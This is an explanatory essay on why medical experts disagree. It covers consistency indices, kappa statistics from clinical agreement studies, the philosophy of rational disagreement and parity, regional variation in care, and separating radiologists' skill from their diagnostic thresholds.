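Experts may also recognise a case they have seen before and repeat their earlier answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make a slip look like part of their style. Researchers can disguise the repeated case or wait longer before showing it again, but during a longer wait a surgeon may learn something that justifies changing the answer.

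### An index built on consistency

Shanteau and his colleague David Weiss turned self-consistency into a measure of expertise that doesn't require experts to agree. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert must discriminate between different cases and treat similar cases consistently. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, is the ratio of the two:

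$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

Ratings need to be consistent and to distinguish between patients. A doctor who gives every patient the same rating is consistent, but the ratings are useless. If a doctor rates patients at random, the ratings will differ between patients, but the same patient is likely to get a different rating the next time.

For numerical ratings, researchers usually measure discrimination by how much an expert's average ratings vary between cases, and inconsistency by how much the ratings vary when the expert rates the same case again. CWS is then the F-ratio from an analysis of variance. In this invented example, three doctors each rate the risk of three patients twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Patient 1 actually has the lowest risk and patient 3 the highest.

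| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 225 |
| Doctor B | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 1 |
| Doctor C | 78, 82 | 48, 52 | 18, 22 | 225 |

For Doctor A, the three averages are 20, 50 and 80. Their variance is 900, which we multiply by 2 because there are two ratings per patient. We then divide by the variance within each pair of ratings, which is 8, to get a score of $1800/8 = 225$. Doctor B makes smaller distinctions and is less consistent, so gets a much lower score.

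Doctor C has the scale exactly backwards but scores as high as Doctor A. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) acknowledges this flaw. It describes a high CWS as necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and adds that someone can get a high score by responding consistently to an irrelevant feature. For example, a doctor who reliably rated patients by their height would score very high.

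To find out how much this matters in practice, the researchers tested the index on tasks with known right answers. Twenty students added and multiplied in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The researchers ranked the participants by CWS and again by how far they were from the right answer or the target. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. For golf, they calculated CWS only from how far the ball travelled from each starting point, without using its distance to the target, so 0.68 is a respectable result. With only twelve golfers, though, the true correlation could easily be much higher or lower.

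Weiss and colleagues also ranked the golfers by how near they came to the group's average distance, which is closer to Einhorn's approach. This ranking correlated with accuracy at 0.89, better than CWS did. But the golfers were all fairly good at putting and were aiming at the same taped X, which they could see, so their misses on either side could cancel out. When surgeons disagree about an operation, we are partly trying to find out whether they have the same target.

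In other tests, CWS rose as trainee air traffic controllers practised and fell when they had more planes to handle. But it has also failed to pick out experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The three groups did not differ significantly in CWS, and scores were unrelated to flight experience. Perhaps a geography student can consistently rate thunderstorms as riskier than drizzle without knowing which conditions a pilot can handle.

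### How an expert can stay wrong

Experience may never correct an expert's false belief, because the feedback that experts get often depends on what they decided. Mahmoudi and Ghaffarzadegan model this effect in *Experts learn to disagree*.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to admit people with chest pain. Admitted patients get more tests, so the doctor finds out when an admission was unnecessary. Patients who go home may have a heart attack later and go to a different hospital. The doctor sees most of the unnecessary admissions but few of the missed heart attacks, and may conclude that it would be better to admit fewer people. Admitting fewer people makes missed heart attacks more common, but the doctor is no more likely to find out about them. In Mahmoudi and Ghaffarzadegan's model, experts develop a growing bias towards options that provide less feedback, and experts from the same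 cohort can come to disagree with each other.

Such a doctor would get a high CWS for consistently sending home the same kinds of patients. A colleague with a different history of feedback might admit those patients just as consistently. Their records could look like a mere difference in style even if one doctor's decisions were causing avoidable deaths.

### Can both experts be reasonable?

Being wrong can mean having a false belief or an unreasonable one, and a belief is often only one of the two. For example, a doctor who trusts a well-run trial can reasonably form a false belief because of a fluke in its results. Philosophers who study evidence have argued about whether two people can reach different conclusions from exactly the same evidence and both be reasonable.

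According to the *uniqueness thesis*, any body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to a given claim: believing it, rejecting it, suspending judgement, or having some particular degree of confidence in it. Roger White defended the thesis in 2005, and Richard Feldman named it in 2007. *Permissivists* deny it. They think the evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response, but not that every response is rational.

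In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call everyone on one side irrational. Defenders of uniqueness can reply, using a point from Alvin Goldman, that people rarely have exactly the same evidence. Jurors, for example, hear the same testimony but bring different experiences to it. Schoenfield accepts that this explains some disagreements but doubts that it explains all of them, since palaeontologists get most of their relevant evidence from books and papers that they can share. If every difference in life experience counted as relevant evidence, it would also be hard to say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher does, because the philosopher may have had experiences that the palaeontologist hasn't.

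Schoenfield also argues that uniqueness requires too much precision. If every raven someone has seen is black, uniqueness implies that there is an exact number of sightings, such as 28, at which it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. It is hard to see what could make 28 right and 27 wrong.

The main objection to permissivism is that it makes beliefs arbitrary. The orthopaedic surgeon Rob Parisien explains this with a version of a thought experiment associated with White, in which a pill lowers your confidence in something from 0.7 to 0.4 without changing your evidence. If both levels are rational, you should not object to taking the pill, but most people would.

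Schoenfield answers that people have different *epistemic standards*, or ways of getting from evidence to beliefs, and that each person regards their own as a good guide to the truth. You would refuse the pill because, by your standards, it would make your beliefs less accurate. Another permissivist, Thomas Kelly, points out that people can reasonably differ in how much they care about believing truths compared with avoiding falsehoods, so one person may need more evidence than another before believing something. Simpson (2017) finds Schoenfield's answer unsatisfying and offers another in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*. Brueckner and Bundy (2012) reconstruct White's arguments in *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* and conclude that they fail. Schoenfield has since suggested in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?* that, on some views, the dispute is very close to being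 merely verbal.

We don't have to settle the debate between uniqueness and permissivism here, because it concerns which beliefs are rational, and a rational belief can still lead someone to choose the worse action. Suppose two surgeons have the same scan and have read the same trials. One is 70% confident that a brace will leave this patient better off than a cast, and the other is 40% confident. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them is irrational. If permissivism is true, both may be rational, and they may rationally recommend different treatments. In either case, the patient's ankle will do better in the brace, better in the cast, or equally well in both. If one treatment is worse, it is still worse even if the surgeon who chose it reasoned well.

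Uniqueness doesn't imply a single best action either. The one rational conclusion from the evidence might be that the cast and the brace are equally good. Surgeons can also differ in confidence and still recommend the same treatment. If the second surgeon were 55% confident in the brace, both would recommend it, as long as the possible gains and losses were about the same size.

### Options on a par

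The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on *parity* is about the value of the options themselves, so it bears directly on action. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", in which case neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. We usually assume that two options must be equally good if neither is better.

The argument relies on small improvements. In the earlier example, surgery scored 0.80 for survival and 0.60 for function, while drugs scored 0.78 and 0.75. Suppose a patient who understands these scores finds neither treatment better after careful thought. A slightly improved drug then raises the function score from 0.75 to 0.76. If the original treatments were equal, the new drug would have to be better than surgery, because it is better than the original drugs. But the patient may reasonably still find neither one better, in which case the original treatments weren't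 equal.

A weighted sum cannot represent this. Surgery and drugs tied when survival had a weight of 15/17, but at that weight the improvement puts drugs ahead by about 0.001, so surgery is no longer optimal. More generally, any reward function gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If some treatments are on a par, then no single reward function fully captures what is good for the patient. Two doctors could then have the same values, make no mistakes and choose differently, and this would not be a case of multiple optima as defined by a reward function.

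Not everyone accepts that parity exists. One alternative explanation is that one treatment is better for the patient, who just can't tell which. Chang responds with cases where such ignorance seems unlikely, such as someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither tastier, even after a slight improvement to one of them. This response is less convincing for medical decisions, since the patient has not lived through both treatments. The philosopher John Broome has argued instead that such comparisons are vague, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

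A patient who ignores small differences would respond to the improved drug in the same way. For this patient, either surgery or drugs could be slightly better, which is the kind of near-tie that a set-valued policy allows. Refusing to switch when the drug improves from 0.75 to 0.76 can therefore show that someone doesn't regard the two treatments as exactly equal, but it isn't enough to show that the treatments are on a par.

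## How often do doctors and surgeons disagree about the same case?

A doctor has to recommend one treatment even when two are tied, on a par or just hard to tell apart. So researchers can show several doctors the same scan or case notes, ask what each would do, and count how often their answers match.

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two doctors agree, but some of that agreement is luck. If two surgeons each picked nine patients in ten by lottery and operated on them, they would agree about 82% of patients. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives as

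$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement, and $P_e$ is the proportion we would expect by chance, given how often each doctor chooses each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two surgeons each assess the same 100 patients, and each would operate on 35 of them:

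| | Surgeon B operates | Surgeon B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A operates | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Surgeon A does not | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 70 patients, which sounds respectable. But if their choices were unrelated, both would operate on $0.35 \times 0.35$, or about 12% of patients, and neither would operate on $0.65 \times 0.65$, or about 42%. So $P_e$ is 0.545, and

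$$\kappa = \frac{0.70-0.545}{1-0.545} \approx 0.34$$

The surgeons' level of agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. At least one surgeon would have operated on 50 of the patients, but the surgeons agreed about only 20 of those.

Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels come from a scale by Landis and Koch. Pieroh, Hohmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A computed tomography based survey study* that the scale's boundaries are arbitrary.

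### How 88% agreement can give a negative kappa

At a Danish shoulder clinic, a specially trained physiotherapist and an orthopaedic surgeon examined the same patients on the same day, without knowing each other's conclusions. Madsen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-professional agreement and collaboration between extended scope physiotherapists and orthopaedic surgeons*, sorted the treatment plans into three groups: no intervention, physiotherapy alone, and anything "possibly invasive", which included surgery, injections and further imaging. The two professions agreed on 60 of 68 patients (88%), which was slightly less than expected by chance (kappa = −0.06).

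This happened because 93% of all plans fell into the "possibly invasive" group. The published totals imply the following table:

| | Surgeon: possibly invasive | Surgeon: physiotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapist: possibly invasive | 60 | 5 |
| Physiotherapist: physiotherapy alone | 3 | 0 |

With totals this lopsided, chance alone would produce 89% agreement, slightly more than the clinicians achieved. Madsen and colleagues also calculated an adjusted kappa, which in effect assumes 50% agreement by chance, and got 0.76.

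Both figures are needed to describe how far the clinicians agreed. They would have treated most of these patients similarly, which is why agreement was 88%. But in eight cases one of them thought physiotherapy was enough, and the other disagreed every time. Kappa is negative because they never chose physiotherapy alone for the same patient, although eight patients are too few to show much.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how kappa can change while the rate of agreement stays the same. Examiners judged whether each of 60 eyes showed bleeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), nearly all of them "yes", and kappa was 0.18. In a rearranged version of the data, with the agreed cases split about evenly between "yes" and "no", the same 88% gave a kappa of 0.77. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance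 Agreement Model* describes another objection to kappa. Two experts may put nearly every case in one category because nearly every case belongs there, and kappa treats much of this agreement as luck, even if it comes from expertise.

We can't rank medical specialties by their kappas because the studies use different mixes of cases. Measured agreement also depends heavily on the choice of categories. For the same shoulder patients, the two professions chose exactly the same combination of treatments only 43% of the time, but shared at least one recommendation 96% of the time.

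### Easy cases and hard cases

Doctors can agree very closely. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists examined images of tissue from breast cancer operations and agreed in 97.3% of 146 evaluations on whether a tumour was present (kappa 0.942). Agreement on treatment can be nearly as close. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT as an educational decision-support tool*, Avsar Kucukkurt, Bora and colleagues (2026) gave three senior nephrologists the notes of 22 hospital patients with kidney problems and asked whether each patient needed dialysis. All three gave the same answer in 19 cases (kappa 0.814). With so few patients, the true kappa could be much lower, and the confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 1. The seniors' majority view matched the decision made by the hospital's more junior kidney doctors in only 17 cases. The junior doctors had less experience but more information than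 the notes contained, so it isn't obvious whose decisions were better.

Doctors can also agree almost unanimously about some patients even when their overall agreement is low. In *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries*, Beckmann and colleagues showed 111 surgeons 27 pelvic injuries and asked whether they would operate on each. Kappa was only 0.39. Yet at least 93% of the surgeons would have operated in four of the cases, and fewer than 9% would have in another five. Most of the disagreement was about the other 18.

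No single figure describes how often doctors disagree, because researchers can get more disagreement by choosing harder cases. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* (Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues, 2020) recommends deliberately including both easy and difficult patients. Its example is a study in which 86 French clinicians judged whether they would use thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from the brain through a catheter, in 41 stroke patients. About a third of the patients clearly qualified under earlier trials, a third were borderline, and a third seemed unsuitable. Some clinicians would have used thrombectomy in about 30% of the patients, and others in nearly all of them.

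### When more information helps

If missing information causes a disagreement, supplying it should make doctors agree more. Licata, Viale and colleagues (2023), in *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, tested this with 16 breast cancer specialists in Italy and the United States. The specialists read the details of 30 patients who had had surgery for early breast cancer, and decided whether each should have chemotherapy as well as hormone treatment. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.47. About two weeks later they saw the same patients with the result of a genetic test of the tumour, which helps predict whether the cancer will return and whether chemotherapy will help. Kappa rose to 0.85. The specialists had split eight to eight over one 41-year-old patient, but 14 of the 16 recommended chemotherapy after seeing her test result.

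The specialists may have different values even if a test result leads them to agree. Suppose one oncologist recommends chemotherapy when the risk of recurrence is above 10% and another when it is above 20%. They will disagree about a patient whose risk seems to be 15%. If a test then moves the estimate to 5% or 40%, they will agree, even though their thresholds haven't changed. A good test can produce this kind of agreement for most patients.

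Neurologists also agreed more as they learned more, but not about every kind of patient. van der Stouwe, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining the Clinical Phenotypic Ground Truth*, asked 38 specialists to classify the involuntary movements of 161 patients, with three specialists for each patient. The specialists first watched a video, then received the patient's history and examination findings, and finally saw the test results:

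| Patients | Video only | With history and examination | With test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.457 | 0.525 | 0.607 |
| One main type of movement | 0.553 | 0.650 | 0.780 |
| Myoclonus-dystonia | 0.104 | 0.161 | 0.219 |
| Functional disorder | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.197 |

Missing information seems to explain a good part of the disagreement about patients with one main type of movement, but it explains little of the disagreement about functional disorders. Doctors recognise these disorders partly by checking whether the movements change when the patient is distracted. The specialists couldn't do this check themselves, so they may have lacked information that no file contained. They were still about 80% confident in their classifications of these patients.

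Early impressions may also have limited the benefit of new information. Specialists changed only 12% of their classifications after reading the history and 11% after seeing the tests. They may usually have been right the first time, or they may have read the new material as confirming what they already thought.

### Vague or awkward categories

Myoclonus-dystonia combines sudden jerks (myoclonus) with sustained muscle contractions (dystonia), and the neurologists had to choose one main type. By the end, 63% of their answers were myoclonus and 18% were dystonia. A neurologist who writes "myoclonus with some dystonia" and another who writes "dystonia with some myoclonus" may be describing the same patient in almost the same way, but their answers count as a disagreement in the study. The disagreement wasn't only about labels, though, since nearly half of those who chose myoclonus reported no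 second type of movement.

The categories were also a problem in *Concordance among experts in assessing apical mucosal preservation during holmium laser enucleation* (Khandekar, Rathinam and colleagues, 2025), a study of prostate surgery. Six experienced surgeons watched the same clips from 60 operations, so none of them had information the others lacked. They rated whether the lining near the muscle that controls urine flow was completely preserved, partially preserved or not preserved. Kappas between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.07 to 0.44, and all six agreed on only 15% of the clips. Most of the disagreements involved "partially preserved", which each reviewer could interpret differently. Khandekar and colleagues mention another team that defined its grades more precisely and reported 93% agreement among three raters.

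The two reviewers who agreed most had trained at the same institution and regularly operated together. The researchers also compared the ratings with patients' outcomes. Among patients whose lining one reviewer rated as completely preserved, 43.5% were leaking urine about six weeks later, compared with 82.4% of those the same reviewer rated as partially preserved. For another reviewer the figures were 58.3% and 66.7%. When the researchers merged the two worse grades, the ratings of three of the six reviewers were significantly related to incontinence.

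Some reviewers may therefore have seen something that the others missed, so part of the disagreement may have come from differences in skill. The evidence for this is tentative, since each comparison involved fewer than 50 patients and the researchers call the findings exploratory. The majority vote of all six reviewers predicted incontinence only slightly better than chance. The researchers wanted to use the ratings to train a computer to assess such videos, but concluded that the ratings were too unreliable.

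A better definition can't help a surgeon who can't see what it refers to. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Classification and stratification in pilonidal sinus disease*, studied a condition in which small holes and tunnels form in the skin near the tailbone. The classification has four types with fairly concrete rules, such as whether the disease extends below the tip of the tailbone. Six surgeons classified each of 90 patients from a photograph and a brief history, and their kappa was 0.52. All six chose the same type for only 38% of the patients, but six-way agreement is a demanding standard, and pairs of surgeons with similar experience agreed about 71% of the time. Trainees agreed with each other as well as specialists did, so inexperience probably wasn't the main cause of disagreement. The surgeons tended to agree less with the original surgeon, who had seen the patient in person,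 than with one another, perhaps because the photographs didn't show enough.

### Different thresholds

In the Netherlands, a national panel of liver surgeons advises on patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the liver. Removing or destroying all the liver tumours is the only treatment that might cure these patients. *Intersurgeon Variability in Local Treatment Planning* (Bond, Kuiper and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,149 of the panel's evaluations. For each one, three randomly selected surgeons looked at the scan and voted on whether the tumours were treatable now, potentially treatable after more drug therapy, or permanently untreatable.

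The three surgeons, whose median experience was 22 years, were unanimous in 50% of evaluations. In 40% they had a minor disagreement, choosing neighbouring categories. In 10%, at least one surgeon thought the tumours were treatable now while another thought they never would be.

Individual surgeons also differed greatly in how often they voted "permanently unresectable." At the first evaluation, one did so for 3% of patients and another for 40%. The panel selected surgeons at random, so it's unlikely that one of them saw much sicker patients by chance. More likely, they had different thresholds for operating. A surgeon might set a high threshold because they believe such operations often fail, because they worry more about a failed operation than about a missed chance of a cure, or because their hospital couldn't do what the patient needed. The votes alone don't show which reason applied,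 but patient outcomes can help, as in research on radiologists who diagnose pneumonia.

The surgeons disagreed in 36% of first evaluations and 60% of later ones. Major disagreements rose from 1% to 17%. At first the surgeons applied a fairly strict criterion, whether one operation could remove all the tumours. Later they could consider every established technique, including operating in two stages, which left more room for judgement. The patients had also had drug treatment by then, and some may have become borderline cases.

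The surgeons became less pessimistic over the years. Votes for "permanently unresectable" at the first evaluation fell from 33% in the earliest fifth of assessments to 13% in the latest fifth. But their overall rate of disagreement didn't change significantly, which suggests that shared experience can shift a group's judgments in the same direction without bringing its members closer to agreement.

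### Agreeing about what is wrong but not what to do

Doctors can disagree about the patient's condition or about how to treat it. In a Markov decision process, a diagnosis is a claim about the state, and a treatment is an action. If one doctor sees blood on a brain scan and another sees none, they can't both be right. Two doctors who agree on the diagnosis but choose different treatments could both be right if the treatments are equally good.

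In the Dutch study, the panel judged that 324 patients had treatable tumours. Surgeons who voted for treatment had to provide a plan, and their plans differed for 77% of these patients. Most often, they disagreed over whether to remove half of the liver or to spare healthy tissue by removing or destroying only the tumours. One surgeon proposed removing half of the liver, with or without smaller procedures, in 4% of plans, while another did so in 63%. The hospitals treating the patients followed the panel's technical plan only 40% of the time. Since nobody randomly assigned patients to the different plans, these figures don't show whether the choice mattered.

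More information about the diagnosis doesn't necessarily produce agreement about treatment. In *The Influence of Computerized Tomography Imaging on Treatment*, surgeons assessed 17 fractures of the thigh bone around a hip implant, first without a CT scan and then with one. Among surgeons who specialised in joint replacement, agreement on the diagnosis rose from a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88, while agreement on treatment fell from 0.69 to 0.52. With only 17 patients, the fall could be due to chance, but the surgeons still disagreed about treatment after seeing the scan. Joint replacement specialists suggested opening the joint in 27% of their answers, compared with 4% for trauma surgeons, perhaps because each group recommended what it did best.

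Pieroh and colleagues had thirteen surgeons assess 60 CT scans of pelvic fractures in older people, using a classification that comes with treatment recommendations. One of the surgeons, who had trained with the classification's originator, served as the reference. In five cases, most of the surgeons gave the fracture the same classification as the reference surgeon but, unlike the reference surgeon, recommended an operation. Pieroh and colleagues think this was probably because newer studies had reported good results from operating on such fractures. If so, the surgeons agreed about the fracture but disagreed about how well an operation would work. The surgeons also varied widely in their choice of procedure, which the researchers attribute mainly to personal preference.

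The most extreme disagreement comes from a small study of fairly minor back injuries at one British hospital. Yuen, Selbi and colleagues (2018), in *Usefulness of antero-posterior radiograph and variability of management in non-major thoracolumbar injuries*, gave four spinal surgeons the X-rays and notes of 52 patients. The four surgeons did not all choose the same plan for any patient. Kappas between pairs of surgeons ranged from −0.084 to 0.075, which means they agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

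This disagreement is less alarming than it sounds, because the surgeons weren't choosing between surgery and bed rest. Most of the eight categories were about which scan to order next and when to see the patient again, such as after two weeks or after six. Agreeing on one of eight options is harder than agreeing on yes or no, and most of these patients ended up without any active treatment. Perhaps several of the plans were about equally good. Yuen and colleagues blame a lack of data on how such injuries develop, in which case one plan may be better without anyone knowing which. We would expect a kappa near zero in either case, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

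### Doctors who contradict themselves

Showing doctors the same case twice can rule out random slips as the main cause of disagreement. If each doctor's two answers match much more often than different doctors' answers do, the doctors must differ in some stable way.

In *Is This Contrast?*, 18 doctors looked at 30 brain scans taken after stroke treatment and judged whether each showed blood, which looks similar to the dye used in the procedure. Kappa between doctors was 0.404. When the doctors read the scans again, the median kappa between their first and second answers was 0.861, and the median doctor changed only two judgements. Each scan either showed blood or didn't, so many of the judgements that doctors repeated must have been wrong both times.

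The gap was smaller for pelvic fractures. The surgeons in the study by Pieroh and colleagues judged the same scans three times, at least two weeks apart. Kappa for whether to operate was 0.54 within surgeons and 0.42 between them. Much of the apparent disagreement between surgeons therefore also reflected surgeons' inconsistency with their own earlier judgments. Some surgeons were far more consistent than others, with individual kappas from 0.49 to 0.95.

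Judgements of severity can be just as unstable. In *Evaluating Inter- and Intraobserver Agreement on Pectus Carinatum Severity and Treatment Outcomes*, surgeons twice rated patients whose breastbone protrudes. The average kappa between a surgeon's first and second ratings was 0.54 for severity before treatment and 0.49 for the result afterwards. In pathology, consistency depends on the diagnosis. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists saw the same breast biopsies again six months later. They agreed with their earlier reports for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells.

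In the thrombectomy study, 20 clinicians answered the questions twice. For 7 of the 41 patients, at least five of them changed their decision. Fahed and colleagues argue that it is misguided to look for the reasons behind such disagreements, because we usually already know that they come from a lack of studies showing which option is best. They would rather the uncertainty led to a trial.

This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to run a trial, but it doesn't fit every disagreement in this section. The genetic test resolved most of the disagreement about chemotherapy without a new trial, and clearer grades might do the same for the prostate videos. Self-contradiction is also ambiguous, because a clinician may change an answer out of carelessness or because the decision is so close that either answer seems fine.

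Another weakness of these studies is that no patient's treatment depends on the answers. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* compared obstetricians' answers on paper with records of real care. The answers closely matched the recorded treatment in 72% of cases the obstetrician had managed and 42% of cases a colleague had managed. The difference suggests that obstetricians have habits that shape both their treatment of patients and their answers on paper, although some may have recognised their own patients. But even for their own cases, more than a quarter of the answers differed substantially from what they had done.

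### Variation between regions

Researchers can also study disagreement indirectly, by comparing how often doctors in different places use a treatment. In 1938 the British doctor J. Alison Glover described unexplained differences in tonsillectomy rates between school districts. The American researcher John Wennberg later made such comparisons systematic, starting with Vermont. He divided the state into small areas, each served by its own hospitals, and compared their surgery rates, admission rates and spending.

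According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, the researchers expected a rural state like Vermont to have too little care, but found large differences in care between neighbouring areas with similar populations. The differences seemed to come from doctors' uncertainty about when to use a service, which reflected a lack of trials, rather than from how ill people were. Studies in Maine found the same pattern. This evidence is less direct than evidence from showing several doctors the same scan, because the patients in two areas are never identical, but it concerns treatments that people actually received.

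Wennberg called variation "unwarranted" if neither illness nor patients' preferences could explain it. Whether a difference is unwarranted depends on the kind of care, and *Associations between utilization rates and patients' health* sets out his three classes. *Effective care* has few alternatives and benefits that far outweigh its risks, so everyone who needs it should get it. *Preference-sensitive care* involves two or more accepted options. *Supply-sensitive care* varies in frequency with the available capacity, such as the number of hospital beds.

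Suppose two towns each have 1,000 similar patients. Doctors in the first town give a certain treatment to 900 patients, and doctors in the second give it to 600.

If the treatment is effective care, such as a drug that prevents many heart attacks and has few side effects, close to 1,000 patients in each town should get it. About 100 patients in the first town and 400 in the second miss a treatment they should have had, which is a failure of care rather than a difference in style.

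Now suppose the treatment is a back operation that relieves pain sooner but has surgical risks. If 900 well-informed patients in the first town want it and 600 in the second do, both rates are right. But if 750 in each town want it, the first town operates on at least 150 people who would have refused if well informed, and the second turns away at least 150 who would have accepted. The treatment rates are the same in both scenarios, so they can't show whether the difference between the towns is justified. Equal rates wouldn't show that the right patients are being treated either, since both towns could be operating on people who don't want the operation.

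Suppose the treatment is a hospital stay, a kind of supply-sensitive care, and the first town has more beds. Its 300 extra stays are hard to justify unless they make people healthier. Studies of health spending often find what economists call the "flat of the curve", where more care brings little or no further benefit. The two towns' policies might be nearly tied on health alone, but the second town's is better if cost also counts.

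Variation is most clearly proper in preference-sensitive care, but only when it is between patients. The patient's preferences can't explain why two surgeons give different advice about the same scan, because there is only one patient. Most of the case descriptions in these studies contain little or nothing about what the patient wants, so the surgeons have to guess or use their own preferences. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* describes the same problem in ordinary practice, where variation often reflects the preferences of physicians rather than those of informed patients.

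Under Wennberg's definition, variation can be unwarranted even when the treatments work about equally well. Suppose every surgeon in one region puts broken ankles in plaster, every surgeon in another uses a removable brace, and neither illness nor patients' wishes explain the difference. That difference is unwarranted. In the trial by Kearney and colleagues, the two treatments gave nearly equal ankle scores, so patients in either region would probably recover about equally well. They could still have a reason to object to not being given a choice, because some would want a brace they could take off to wash and others would rather not have to manage one.

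## Can differing values be told apart from differing skill?

The Dutch liver surgeons' votes could not show why some of them were much more pessimistic than others, and a machine trained only on those votes could not learn the reason either. To tell values from skill, researchers also need to know how often each doctor was wrong, and in which direction.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) could tell differing values apart from differing skill among radiologists who read chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. Their paper, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2022.

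### Judging the case and choosing a threshold

Chan and colleagues divide a decision into two steps. The doctor first judges how likely the patient is to have the disease, then decides whether that is likely enough to act on. Skill is accuracy at the first step. The second step depends on values, here meaning how bad the doctor considers a miss (sending home someone who has pneumonia) compared with a false alarm (giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't). These values correspond to the weights on survival and function in the earlier choice between surgery and drugs.

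Suppose a radiologist scores 1,000 X-rays by how much each one looks like pneumonia, and 100 of the patients really have it. The radiologist then diagnoses everyone above some cut-off. Here are invented results for three possible cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Diagnoses | Cases caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 105 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| Medium | 215 | 80 | 135 | 20 |
| Lenient | 455 | 95 | 360 | 5 |

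A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of sick patients the radiologist catches against the share of healthy patients who get a false alarm. The strict cut-off catches 60% of sick patients and falsely flags 5% of healthy ones. The figures are 80% and 15% for the medium cut-off, and 95% and 40% for the lenient one. Skill determines the curve. This radiologist can't catch 95% of sick patients while falsely flagging only 5% of healthy ones, whatever the cut-off, but a better radiologist might.

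Values determine which point on the curve is best. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as three false alarms should choose the strict cut-off, and someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms should choose the lenient one.

If radiologists had the same skill and differed only in their values, they would all be on the same curve. Those who diagnosed more patients would have more false alarms but the same number of misses or fewer. Each extra diagnosis could prevent at most one miss.

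This lets us compare two radiologists' skill without knowing their values, as long as they see similar patients and one is at least as good as the other at every cut-off. If Smith diagnoses more patients than Jones and also misses more, Smith must be less skilled. Smith must also be less skilled if he diagnoses 10 fewer patients per 1,000 and misses 15 more, since a stricter cut-off could explain at most 10 of those misses. But if Smith diagnoses 10 fewer and misses 5 more, they could be equally skilled, or either could be better. So even with data on misses, we can only sometimes separate skill from values without further assumptions.

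### More diagnoses and more misses

The veterans' hospitals usually gave an X-ray to whichever radiologist was on call, so who read the image was more or less random among patients who came to the same place at similar times. Economists call this quasi-random assignment.

The researchers started with about 5.5 million X-rays from 1999 to 2015. They left out patients who had another emergency chest X-ray in the previous 30 days, records with missing information, and radiologists with very few cases. This left 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. Some summaries of the study give the starting total of X-rays and others the final one. SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses*, a Stanford account of the published version, gives the final total as 4.67 million.

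A miss was a patient who left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next 10 days. False alarms are harder to count, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. But if X-rays are assigned to radiologists at random, each radiologist's patients should have pneumonia at about the same rate. Chan and colleagues estimate this rate at 5.1%. If a radiologist diagnoses 10% of patients and misses 1%, then 4.1% were correctly diagnosed and the remaining 5.9% were false alarms. The 5.1% comes from a statistical model, without which the data only show that the rate is between 1.5% and 7.4%. The comparison of Smith and Jones doesn't depend on this number.

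The radiologists differed considerably. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. For misses, the same comparison gives 0.2% and 1.8%. (These figures exclude an estimated third of X-rays that doctors ordered for unrelated reasons, such as a broken rib.)

Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, with about 29 additional misses for every 100 additional diagnoses. If the radiologists had differed only in their values, those who diagnosed more should have missed less.

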